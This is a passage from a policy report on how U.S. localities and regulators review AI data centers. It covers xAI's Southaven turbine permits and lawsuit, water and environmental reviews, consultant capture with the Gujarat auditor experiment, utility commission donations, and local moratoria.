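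An xAI subsidiary later obtained a permit for a different set of turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, below both the 100-ton and 250-ton thresholds. The NAACP and the group Young, Gifted & Green appealed. In December 2025 the Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online timeline. Mootness means that a ruling would no longer make a practical difference, so the dismissal did not settle whether the company should have had a permit from the start.

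### What Mississippi knew about the Southaven turbines

xAI built its next power plant about a mile from its Colossus 2 data center, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On July 25, 2025 Brent Mayo, an xAI vice president, emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company could install turbines there without permits. The department agreed four days later, on two conditions. Each turbine had to stay on its trailer, which in the department's view made it "mobile," and had to leave within 12 months. The first three arrived on August 1.

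The company's consultant, Trinity Consultants, then kept the department informed by email. The NAACP attached the 2025 emails to its complaint, and Gizmodo described later ones that the Southern Environmental Law Center had obtained. The center and another environmental law group, Earthjustice, represent the NAACP.

| Date | What the emails told the department |
|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | Three turbines on site, about 16 planned |
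| September 6 | 17 planned |
| September 10 | 18 planned, with a capacity of 400.5 megawatts |
| November 25 | The arrival date of each of the 18 |
| December 11 | 18 ready to run, nine more due within a week |
| Late March to early May 2026 | 19 more installed, for a total of 46 |

By June 2026 the number had reached 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

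The department therefore knew how many turbines there were and when they arrived, but it lacked the information a permit application would have provided. Mississippi requires applicants to state their expected emissions, and the state's permit board then adopts that figure as a binding limit or sets a stricter one. A major source must also submit air modeling and an analysis of pollution controls, and the public can comment. Because the department treated the turbines as exempt, none of this applied to xAI. Having more engineers would not have changed that unless one of them had persuaded the department to read the law differently.

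The NAACP's lawyers estimated that the first 27 turbines, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the major-source threshold. The figure assumes that the turbines run all year, which is how the law measures potential emissions. At half that output, they would still emit about 850 tons. Thirteen of the turbines, with 313 of the 495 megawatts, had water injection but no selective catalytic reduction, which can remove 90 percent or more of the nitrogen oxides.

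### How outside groups checked

Outside groups relied on public records, photographs and thermal images. An aerial photograph from October 31, 2025 showed 18 turbines at Southaven, and thermal images from the same day showed at least nine of them running. Satellite photographs from February, March and April 2026 showed at least 27. Photographs can also show which turbines have catalytic equipment, because it comes with a large, boxy exhaust duct and a stack at least as tall as a three-story building. On January 8, 2026, some of the newest turbines still lacked some of this equipment. Trinity had told the department that those turbines would stay off until the equipment was in place, which thermal images could check.

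In mid-January the EPA finalized new standards for gas turbines. According to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, thermal drone footage by the news organization Floodlight showed unpermitted turbines operating nearly two weeks after the agency ruled that such turbines need permits.

A thermal image is good evidence that a turbine was hot at one moment, but it can't measure how many tons of gas came out or how often the turbine ran that month. An agency needs monitors in the exhaust to measure those, or at least stack tests combined with records of running hours. Thermal images are still stronger evidence than a company's count, because anyone with an aircraft or a satellite image can repeat the observation.

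### The permit for 41 turbines

While the exempt turbines ran, the xAI subsidiary MZX Tech applied for a permit to build a permanent plant at the same address, with 41 turbines of different models. On December 22, 2025, Jeffrey Bland of the state's permits division sent the EPA a first draft. He wrote that "the directive from my upper management" was to publish it for comment by January 15, according to Our Tupelo. That gave federal staff 24 days, including the holidays, to suggest changes before publication.

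Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February, and the state's seven-member permit board approved the plant unanimously on March 10. The company estimated in its application that the plant could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants and at least 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year (Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*). A department spokesperson said the draft "met all legal and technical requirements for issuance" (VCPost's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026)). The emails are evidence of haste but don't identify an error in the permit, though a reviewer with less time is less likely to find one.

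The permit does have a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides than the exempt turbines had.

| | 27 exempt turbines | 41 permitted turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (megawatts) | 495 | 1,200 |
| Nitrogen oxides (tons a year) | About 1,700, by the NAACP's estimate | 423, by permit limit |
| Tons per megawatt | 3.4 | 0.35 |

If the NAACP's estimate is right, the permit process cut the pollution allowed per megawatt by about 90 percent. That would be good evidence that permits can work even when an agency is rushed, and it would also suggest how much the exemption harmed the neighbors.

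A plant that meets the national standards can still harm people's health. An outside study put the yearly health damage from the permanent turbines' particle pollution at $30 million to $44 million, according to the NAACP. Permit law requires that the air meet the standards and that the plant use the best available controls. The board did not have to weigh medical costs against the data center's value. Noise also fell largely outside the decision, though one resident played the board a recording of the hum he hears from his yard. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed the permit in April on behalf of the NAACP and two local groups.

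### The lawsuit and the defenses

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when the government does not. The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech over the exempt turbines on April 14, 2026, seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it asked the court to halt the turbines while the case went on.

xAI's main defense was that it had done what its regulator told it to do. The department's position, according to DeSoto County News, was that the federal requirements for "mobile" turbines did not cover temporary ones, which then meant turbines running for less than a year. A company that asks the state in writing and receives a written answer has some claim to fairness. The exemption is harder to defend as a reading of the law. Federal turbine standards count a turbine as stationary even if it sits on a vehicle, as long as it does not move while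 it works, and Mississippi's list of exemptions has none for temporary sources. The Southaven machines weigh more than 200,000 pounds each and are about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig, and the NAACP says they stand on concrete pads.

In June the U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case and end it, with a supporting statement from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The government argued that a citizens' suit could not proceed over its objection, and cited national security and the military's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi also asked for the case to end. The EPA's January rule had undercut the exemption at issue. But in July the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the motion, as Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*.

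On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026)). On October 30, she denied xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She found that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but that this view did not bind the court, and that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules (Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026)).

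The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026), but her ruling removes the company's simplest way to win. xAI's reliance on the department's letter may still reduce any penalty, since the Clean Air Act requires courts to consider good faith. The penalty for one violation lasting from August 1, 2025 to the day of the ruling would be at most about $57 million, which is small next to the billions a campus of this size costs. An order to shut down the turbines or add controls would probably matter more to the company.

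The lawsuit has provided some of the scrutiny that the state did not. But that scrutiny required two environmental law groups, an aircraft, records requests and many months, during which the number of turbines more than doubled. By late October, the plaintiffs alleged that the plant emitted over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

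### What a permit file leaves out

A permit file is good evidence of what a company asked for and what an agency allowed. The Southaven file lists 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1,200 megawatts and a limit for each pollutant, but those turbines are not the ones that ran in 2025, and the permit omits dozens of other machines that stood on the same land. Permit files also give potential rather than actual emissions, so adding up permitted tons across a state will overstate pollution from generators that rarely run. The total will also miss equipment without a permit.

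Southaven is probably not typical. Lawyers chose the case because the plant was large and the exemption weak, and the lawsuit made the emails public. The case shows that a state agency can know about a large plant for months without demanding an application, but not how many other states have done the same with smaller sites.

### Environmental review in Minnesota

A general environmental review can bring together facts that are otherwise split among separate permits, but only if it studies the actual project. Minnesota's environmental policy law usually requires a city or other public body to complete a worksheet on a large development, using data from the developer. The public has 30 days to comment. If the project could have significant environmental effects, the public body must order a full environmental impact statement.

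A Minnesota city can instead study a whole area before it knows exactly what developers will build there. In an Alternative Urban Areawide Review, the city chooses one or more development scenarios, estimates their combined traffic, water use and pollution, and writes a plan to reduce the harm. A later project that fits the review's assumptions needs no review of its own.

This method suits a business park where twenty ordinary buildings will go up over ten years, since twenty separate reviews would miss their combined effect. It suits a data center poorly if the scenario describes generic industrial space. Suppose the scenario is a million square feet of warehouses that use 40 gallons of water a day per 1,000 square feet (a figure chosen for this example), or 40,000 gallons a day in total. A 100-megawatt data center with the same floor area, cooled entirely by evaporation, would need about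 900,000 gallons a day, more than 20 times as much. The scenario might also include no backup generators.

The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit law group, and local residents have sued several cities over reviews of this kind. They argue that the cities studied broad categories such as light industry without naming a data center, so the public could not comment on the real project. Cities can answer that the method exists to study land before a developer has settled on a design, and that the scenarios should cover the largest development the plan allows. A developer may also have no tenant yet, as in Fort Meade, Florida, so nobody can supply final water or power figures.

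The argument for the cities is strongest when the review sets numerical limits and the data center stays under them. If a study caps water use at 500,000 gallons a day, it matters little what the study calls the building. The argument is weakest when officials already knew, perhaps under a nondisclosure agreement, that a data center was likely and still published figures for warehouses.

Judges check whether the city considered the important issues and had enough evidence for its conclusion, without redoing the environmental study. A court can send an inadequate review back to the city, but it won't calculate the missing water demand, and a city without a water engineer may have to depend on the developer's consultant again.

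### Water on the hottest day

Even an accurate annual water figure can mislead, because data centers that cool by evaporation use far more water on hot days, when residents also use the most. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data center's peak-day use can be 6 to more than 30 times its average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for other customers. The paper proposes an index that divides the water a facility evaporates on its peak day by the most its local utility can deliver in a day.

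Suppose a data center uses an average of 300,000 gallons of water a day and 3 million on its hottest day. The town's water plant can deliver 10 million gallons a day and already sends out 8 million in a heat wave. The data center would use only 3 percent of the plant's capacity on an average day, but its use on the hottest day would leave the town 1 million gallons short. If 80 percent of the water it uses on the hottest day evaporates, the index is 24 percent.

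Across ten U.S. sites, the index ranged from 0.2 percent to 134 percent. A facility above 100 percent would evaporate more water than the whole system can deliver, so the utility would have to expand or the developer would have to change the cooling. Lebanon, Indiana, expects to take six years to expand its supply enough for a Meta campus to reach full water capacity. The sites are all in the U.S. because standard figures on utility capacity are easiest to find there, so the range may leave out small towns whose utilities publish little.

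The effect of a water withdrawal also depends on the river. Akinade and colleagues cite an estimate that withdrawing 14 million liters a day (about 3.7 million gallons) would take 0.05 percent of the available drought flow in the Missouri River and 104 percent in Arizona's Salt River. A county that copied its water rules from a place on the Missouri could approve a project that its own river can't supply.

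According to the same review, agencies generally judge each project on its own, even where several data centers share a river or a water system. Ten projects that each take 8 percent of a system's spare capacity would look modest individually but together use 80 percent of it. According to the review, no dataset connects a facility's cooling demand with the local utility's capacity and the state of the streams. As of 2025, no jurisdiction had created a water permit category specifically for data centers.

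### Missing data in Georgia

Georgia has no general law that makes a private developer study all of a project's environmental effects. Its environmental policy act covers state agencies' own projects. Regional commissions review very large developments, but their findings do not bind the county. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences for water, drawing on a half-day meeting of local leaders, experts and residents in Atlanta in November 2025.

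Data centers in Georgia typically buy water from a city or county utility rather than pumping their own. The state's permit then generally covers the utility's total withdrawal for all its customers. The utility has meter readings, but a planner in the next county may not be able to see them. The participants saw an urgent need for data on the facilities' combined effect. They proposed public reports of each data center's water use and a study of local water supply before approval. They also suggested a special commission for Atlanta or a larger role for regional water councils, since no single body now plans for all the demand.

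The state's environmental agency considers water sources south of metropolitan Atlanta too small to supply much water to cities and industry, yet developers often choose that area. Rogers and colleagues also say that data centers could need as much as a quarter of a community's water supply. These claims deserve some caution because the agency's view comes from a 1991 report, and the one-quarter estimate, from a 2023 article, is a maximum rather than a typical figure. The workshop's five speakers came from a regional planning agency and from energy, environmental, political and science groups, and none represented a water utility or a data center company. The workshop is therefore better evidence of which facts planners lack than of how much water the industry uses.

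Electricity figures in Georgia are incomplete too, because the public copies of the utility commission staff's testimony leave out the data centers' actual use. A county planner who wants to estimate cooling water from megawatts may lack both numbers and have to ask the developer or rely on whoever comes to the hearing, as Monroe County's zoning board did. If the utility shared meter readings with planners each month, they could check the developer's estimate, and the next county could compare its own applicant's forecast with a measured figure.

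## Who hires and pays the experts: theories of capture, an experiment and county cases

Planners who can't measure a data center's noise or water use have to rely on an expert's estimate, and in most cases the developer has chosen and paid that expert. A county can hire its own expert instead. Palm Beach County, Florida, made plans in September 2026 to do so, and within a month it faced questions about a conflict of interest. Both kinds of hiring raise doubts about whether an expert's findings depend on who pays. Four economists tested this with factories and their pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

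### Three problems called capture

Writers on regulation use the word "capture" for at least three problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler described capture by interest, arguing that industries usually get the regulation they want. A few companies each stand to gain a lot from a favorable rule, while each customer loses only a little, so the companies organize and most customers don't. The companies can then offer politicians votes, money and jobs. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railroads hauled freight over short distances, because trucks threatened that business most.

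Under this kind of influence, a public body can have all the facts and still decide in the industry's favor. Evidence of it would be a run of decisions that go against the advice of the body's own staff and come after donations or job offers. A single decision is weak evidence. DeSoto County's commissioners sided with a developer against their own planners, which fits Stigler's theory. But commissioners in a poor county might have done the same for the tax revenue, and the county later refused the developer's expansion.

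A body that wants to bargain hard may also have to rely on the applicant's figures because nobody else has any. The law professor Wendy Wagner described a related problem in 2010, which she called "information capture," in which companies send an agency more technical material than it can sort through. Too much information can leave regulators as dependent on a company as too little. Louisiana's commissioners never saw how Meta calculated its electricity demand, while FirstEnergy's regulators had its accounts and still missed the mislabeled lobbying expenses.

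If the problem is that the deciding body depends on the applicant for information, the errors should mostly favor the applicant and should shrink once the body gets independent data. Georgia's commission staff found such errors after getting Georgia Power's data, but they still agreed to a settlement with all the capacity the company wanted, so better information alone did not decide that case.

Experts hired by a public body may soften their advice if they earn most of their income from the industry, or hope to. This is called consultant capture, and the officials who receive the advice may never know it has happened. To prove it, a researcher would have to show that the same expert gives different answers depending on who hires them, which is rarely possible because nobody sees the report the expert would have written for another client.

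### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's pollution control board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the more polluting ones to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and exhaust, and reported to the plant and the board.

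The rules included many of the safeguards a county might put in a consultant's contract. Each audit team needed four members with degrees in science or engineering and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could take away a firm's certificate for a false report.

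Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

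The economists and the board randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system for 2009 and 2010. A lottery assigned each plant its auditor, who received 45,000 rupees from a common fund whatever the report said. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings at the same spots, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

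Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old system, without telling the plants' auditors. The table gives approximate shares of all readings for eight pollutants, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Lottery, common fund and re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the legal limit, according to the re-check | 44% | 39% |
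| Readings above the legal limit, according to the auditor | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations missing from the auditors' reports | 65% | 14% |

Under the old system, the board learned of about one violation in three. The underreporting was clearest for particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

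The colleges did not find the same cluster just under the limit, which is evidence that auditors were making up numbers. The cluster alone would not prove this. Plants might have cleaned up only as much as the law required, or the board, under pressure from industry, might have set the limit at a level that plants could just meet, which would be capture of Stigler's kind. In either case the colleges would have found the cluster too. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still put 39 percent of the particle readings in that band, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

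For a county, the most useful result is that the same audit firm reported more pollution at plants the lottery had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The comparison covers firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the new system. When the economists matched each reading with its re-check, however, the difference within firms was smaller, and a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the new system had no effect.

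Plants also polluted less once their auditors were more honest. About six months after the last audits, average pollution readings were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system than under the old one. Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Most of the reduction was in wastewater. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

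Honest reports led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because the board rarely took strong action against smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when a plant was more than ten times over.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. They doubt higher fees alone would have done much, since an unchecked auditor can simply keep the extra money. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

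### How far the result applies to American consultants

The data center record contains no evidence that American consultants invent readings. A consultant who wants to help a developer has little need to, because a study of an unbuilt data center is a forecast that depends on the consultant's assumptions. An engineer can, for example, model the fans at 80 percent speed and defend the choice. The slant may not even be deliberate. Some management researchers, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. If they are right, even an honest engineer can give a county a slanted noise study.

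Forecasts are also harder to re-check than measurements. In Gujarat, a college could test a chimney ten days after the auditor did, but nobody can measure the noise of an unbuilt data center. A state could instead pay a second engineer to rerun a random sample of noise or air models from the equipment data, without relying on the first engineer's assumptions. It could also compare each consultant's past forecasts with measurements from finished sites. Consultants would then have a reputation for accuracy to protect, but the comparison requires noise and water records that most localities don't collect.

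Another obstacle is that a small county may have too few applications for a lottery. The experiment had 473 plants and 42 audit firms in its first year. A county with a two-person planning office, such as Logan County, Colorado, may see only one hyperscale application in many years, so a state agency or an association of counties would have to run the lottery for it.

The nearest American evidence comes from finance, where companies that borrow money usually pay an agency to rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. The effect persisted despite American professional rules and the presence of a few large agencies with reputations to lose. The paper also quotes a former Indian environment minister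 on the country's environmental impact assessments: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report." In most American counties, the developer likewise supplies the noise and traffic studies.

### Four ways to hire an expert

| Who chooses the expert | Where the money comes from | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | The applicant | Virginia's sound assessments | The expert depends on the developer |
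| The agency | The applicant, project by project | Michigan townships | The expert may want work from other developers |
| The agency | Fees from all applicants | Logan County's planned fee increase | As above, and fee income stops when applications do |
| A shared pool, by lottery | A common fund | Gujarat | It needs many cases and someone to run it |

When the applicant hires the consultant, the public pays nothing, and the consultant can get design details directly from the people who have them. But the applicant usually sees the draft first and can replace a consultant whose results it dislikes. A county that receives one noise study cannot tell whether the applicant discarded an earlier one.

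When a township chooses the expert and bills the developer, the developer no longer chooses who reviews its project. The township should collect the money before the work starts, or the developer can argue over the invoice while the application is pending. Paying experts from general fees further reduces the developer's influence, because no single developer's payment supports the review. It also lets the county pay for work between applications, such as drafting rules. Palm Beach County's $2 million ceiling would be only 0.2 percent of the cost of a $1 billion hyperscale campus. The same bill would be ruinous for a small warehouse, so a county would need to scale its fees, perhaps by megawatts.

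San Diego County keeps consultants on call by signing contracts before it has a particular job for them. This saves weeks when a deadline is running, and a developer can't influence which firms are under contract. Staff still assign the jobs, though, and could choose a firm they expect to agree with them. Assigning jobs by lottery would prevent that too, which would protect a developer from a county that wanted a reason to refuse.

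A county can control who chooses and pays its own expert, but it has much less control over that expert's other clients. The size of this problem depends on four quantities. A consultant has a financial reason to soften a report when

p × W > q × D

where p is the added chance that a frank report loses the firm its industry work, W is what that work is worth, q is the chance that someone catches a softened report, and D is what the firm would then lose.

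Suppose a firm earns $3 million a year from data center developers, and giving a county a frank report raises its chance of losing that work by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is $300,000, more than many counties would pay for the whole report. If a second expert re-checks a fifth of all reports and always notices when one has been softened, the firm must stand to lose more than $1.5 million if caught for a frank report to be more profitable.

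The Gujarat system changed both sides of this inequality. The lottery lowered p because a plant could no longer drop its auditor, and the re-checks raised q. In most American counties nobody re-checks the county's own consultant, so q is close to zero. Few engineers make this calculation, and many would refuse to soften a report at any price. But developers can give more work to the firms whose reports they like, so softer reports may become more common even if no individual engineer changes a number.

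### Palm Beach County's consultants

On September 24, 2026, Palm Beach County's commissioners unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale AI data centers to give officials time to research and draft rules (Dorsainvil, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*, 2026). The same day, the county dropped its plan for a resident task force and decided to hire consultants for up to $2 million (Hoffman, *Palm Beach County scraps resident task force for AI data centers*, 2026).

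Staff then proposed a $225,000 contract with a consulting firm to advise on noise, electricity and water. On October 22 the commissioners voted against it, according to Vero Patriot's *Palm Beach County Commission Votes Against Hiring AI Data Center Consultant* (2026). Before the vote, a resident accused them of "putting the fox in the hen house" and asked whether the county was interviewing anyone else. Some of the distrust was probably about Project Tango. Staff had approved the project's expansion two weeks earlier, after its lawyer threatened legal action, as Hoffman (2026) reported in *Project Tango attorney threatened legal action*.

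By the end of the hearing, some commissioners wanted to revisit the staff's recommendation and others preferred residents. Lopez (2026) reported in *Conflict of interest?* that the county, which had switched from residents to consultants within the previous month, was moving back toward a community task force.

Vero Patriot's account omits the firm's name and its clients, so readers cannot tell from it whether the resident was right. To judge that, residents would need to know how much of the firm's income comes from data center developers and utilities, whether it has worked for Project Tango's owner, and whether the contract would bar it from such work for a few years afterward. A county that publishes these facts with the proposed contract lets critics make specific objections.

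The choice of firm mattered more here than in a review of one application, because this firm would have helped to write the rules. Project Tango's lawyer had argued that staff could demand only the studies that the zoning code mentions. Whoever drafts the new code therefore influences what staff can ask of every later developer. A consultant with developers as clients could leave out a requirement for a low-frequency noise study, and few commissioners would notice the omission.

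A task force of residents would be independent of developers, but its members might live next to a proposed site, and most could not check a noise model. The county could use both a task force and a consultant. Residents could decide what the rules should protect and help choose the consultant, who would then work out which limits are achievable. Either way, any delay in appointing an adviser would use up part of the twelve-month moratorium.

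### A study from a development authority

When a public body wants a project, a study it orders is not necessarily independent. In Statesboro, Georgia, the Development Authority of Bulloch County ordered an economic study of a data center that a company from the Augusta area had proposed for about 26 acres. The study projected a $1.2 billion investment over ten years, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Burkhalter data center forecast, by DABC-ordered study, to bring $1.2B investment* (2026). The city's planning commission recommended approval on August 4, two weeks before the city council's public hearing.

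The developer had not ordered the study, but development authorities exist to attract investment, so this one had its own reasons to welcome a large figure. The $1.2 billion also included spending by a still-unidentified end user. End users normally buy the servers, which are usually the most expensive part of an AI data center, so much of the total probably depended on assumptions about a company that had not signed up.

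A city planner could still roughly check the figure, about $45 million an acre, against finished data centers of similar size. The planner could also ask how much of the total is buildings, which will stay on the tax rolls for decades, and how much is servers, which lose value within a few years.

### Campaign money at utility commissions

Utility commissions employ their own experts, so they rely less on consultants than counties do. The main concern about commissioners' independence is closer to Stigler's, because in ten states voters elect the commissioners, who have to raise campaign money.

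Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee. What could go wrong?*, published just before the November 2024 elections, covers donations of $250 or more to the 54 commissioners elected in nine of those states over ten years. It leaves out Nebraska, which has no private electric utilities. Fossil fuel companies, power companies and related groups gave about $13.5 million, which was 35 percent of the total and about $250,000 per commissioner. Renewable energy interests gave $5.1 million. The fossil fuel and utility share was almost 55 percent in Alabama, nearly 43 percent in Louisiana and 12 percent in Mississippi.

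These shares depend on whom the reporters counted as related. Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi bar regulated utilities from giving directly to commissioners, but contractors, lawyers and political committees with ties to the utilities can still give. Jeremy Oden, an Alabama commissioner, received about $1.3 million from such sources, roughly 80 percent of his campaign funds. His campaign said that he had taken nothing from regulated utilities, which can also be true. The totals also leave out money that never reaches a candidate's account, such as the nearly $4.2 million that Arizona's dominant utility gave in 2016 to a committee that supported the utility's preferred commissioners.

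It is harder to show that the money changed any decision. Floodlight found that commissioners serve 5.9 years on average nationwide, 7.4 years where voters elect them, and 9.2 years where fossil fuel and utility interests provide at least 30 percent of campaign money. Donors may be keeping friendly commissioners in office, or they may prefer to give to incumbents who look likely to win. Georgia, where nearly a third of the money came from these interests, had held no commission elections since 2020 because of lawsuits, so its commissioners stayed in office longer for a reason unrelated to donations.

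Individual commissioners' records give mixed evidence on whether donations influence votes. Bob Anthony of Oklahoma received 65 percent of his donations from utilities and fossil fuel interests, yet he often cast the only vote against policies that he said made customers pay for utilities' mistakes. In 2022 he opposed a plan to spread the cost of a winter storm over customers' future gas bills. When Floodlight asked why the other commissioners had voted for it, he said, "Follow the money." A spokesman for the commission replied that correlation does not prove causation.

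New Mexico comes closer to a test, because it switched from elected to appointed commissioners in 2023. The new commission gave the state's main utility about a quarter of the rate increase it had asked for and ordered it to return about $115 million in excess profits. The utility appealed the decision. But the same law required commissioners to have degrees in fields related to energy, so expertise may explain the change just as well as independence from donors does. One New Mexico energy activist preferred the elected commission, because campaign records had let her trace the utility's influence and campaign against it.

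None of this measures money from data center companies. But in most large-load cases the utility and the data center want the same approvals, so a commissioner who is friendly to the utility will tend to help both.

### Job moves

Stigler counted jobs among the things an industry can offer. A commissioner who hopes to work for a utility has a reason not to anger it.

Studies of other agencies have found that such moves can have opposite effects. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that U.S. patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for firms defending the agency's targets had, on the whole, been tougher enforcers. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning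 hard cases against its clients.

The patent result probably applies better to commissioners, who rule on one company's requests much as a patent examiner does. Analysts and lawyers on a commission's staff are more like the SEC's lawyers, since a reputation for strong testimony or sharp cross-examination can get them hired. A ban on later industry jobs would therefore make more sense for commissioners than for staff. Applying it to staff would also make their posts even harder to fill at a commission like Maryland's, which already loses candidates over pay.

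### When experienced experts all have industry clients

Strict independence rules could leave a county with no qualified experts to hire. Many of the engineers who understand a hyperscale data center's cooling and power systems learned by designing them. A reviewer who has never worked for the industry may miss a weak assumption that an insider would spot. And if a $225,000 contract barred a firm from working for developers for years, a sensible firm would turn it down or charge much more.

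Some of the expertise these bodies need is scarcer than the rest. Rooftop fans make noise the same way on a data center as on a hospital, so an acoustic engineer who has never worked for a data center can review most of a noise study. Likewise, a hydrologist with no data center experience can review most of a study of a river. Far fewer people can judge how much of its announced load an AI campus will use, but even for that, Georgia's commission found two outside consultants who, with its own staff, criticized Georgia Power's forecast in detail.

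Audit firms in Gujarat could keep their industry clients, and some that did still reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them by lottery. Once the fee covered the cost of the work, more auditors volunteered than the new system could use, so low fees explained part of the apparent shortage of reliable auditors. Colleges re-checked the audits. They had the right skills and could not compete for these plants' business. State universities could do the same for American counties, provided they disclosed any research money from utilities and technology companies.

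This suggests a narrower rule than a ban on firms with industry clients. A county could exclude firms that currently work for the applicant or its utility, require the others to disclose their clients, and have a second expert re-check some of their work. The reviewer of a gigawatt campus would also need months to learn the design. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor has to learn a complicated client. For a data center, that could mean keeping one reviewer from the first application through the first summer of noise measurements.

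## Moratoria and what followed them

Hiring an independent reviewer and writing the rules the reviewer will apply each take months. A developer can file an application before a county has done either, so many localities have stopped accepting applications. In most cases the zoning code doesn't mention data centers, and staff might have to approve one by right. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveyed local moratoria on data centers and energy projects and found that data center moratoria cited this gap in the code more often than any other reason.

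A board can usually adopt a moratorium in one round of meetings, and courts generally defer to moratoria that are temporary and have a planning purpose. The median length is a year. The locality is supposed to spend that time learning how other places regulate data centers, checking its water and power supply, and drafting rules.

Bommarito analyzed the texts of 348 moratoria, most of them on data centers. About 65 percent stated an intention to study the subject, but only 13 percent called for a water assessment, 9 percent for a study of the grid, and 6 percent for anything on noise or generators. These figures probably understate the work that followed, because a board can order a water study without writing it into the moratorium, but they suggest that many boards voted before anyone had planned the work. Fifty-nine percent of the texts did not define what the locality was pausing, so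 a developer could argue that its "colocation center" was not a data center.

### Projects a pause does not reach

Moratoria often don't cover the projects that alarmed people. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, stopped taking applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but two projects already in permitting continued under the old rules, according to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026). Independence, Missouri, exempted a project by the AI cloud company Nebius that was already under review.

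Only 23 percent of the texts Bommarito analyzed list any exemptions, but a moratorium that lists none may still fail to stop an earlier project. A developer who holds a permit or has spent heavily can claim rights under the old rules, and a 2025 Indiana law forbids localities from applying moratoria to pending applications. Montgomery County, Maryland, went further than most. Its 18-month pause covers every large data center without a building permit, S&P Global (2026) reported. Broad pauses also carry legal risk, and Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium within weeks when a developer sued (Texas Public Radio, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, 2026).

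Only about 4 percent of the moratorium texts suspend the legal time limits for deciding applications. Without such a clause, the time limit may keep running while the moratorium forbids staff to work on the application.

A county's moratorium usually applies only outside its cities, and it does not bind the utility commission or the air agency, which can keep reviewing the same campus. In Pennsylvania and Virginia, localities have no power to adopt a moratorium.

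### How many places have paused

Published counts of local action range from 42 to 603. S&P Global reported one count from the Bipartisan Policy Center, and McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) gives another.

| Who counted | As of (2026) | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
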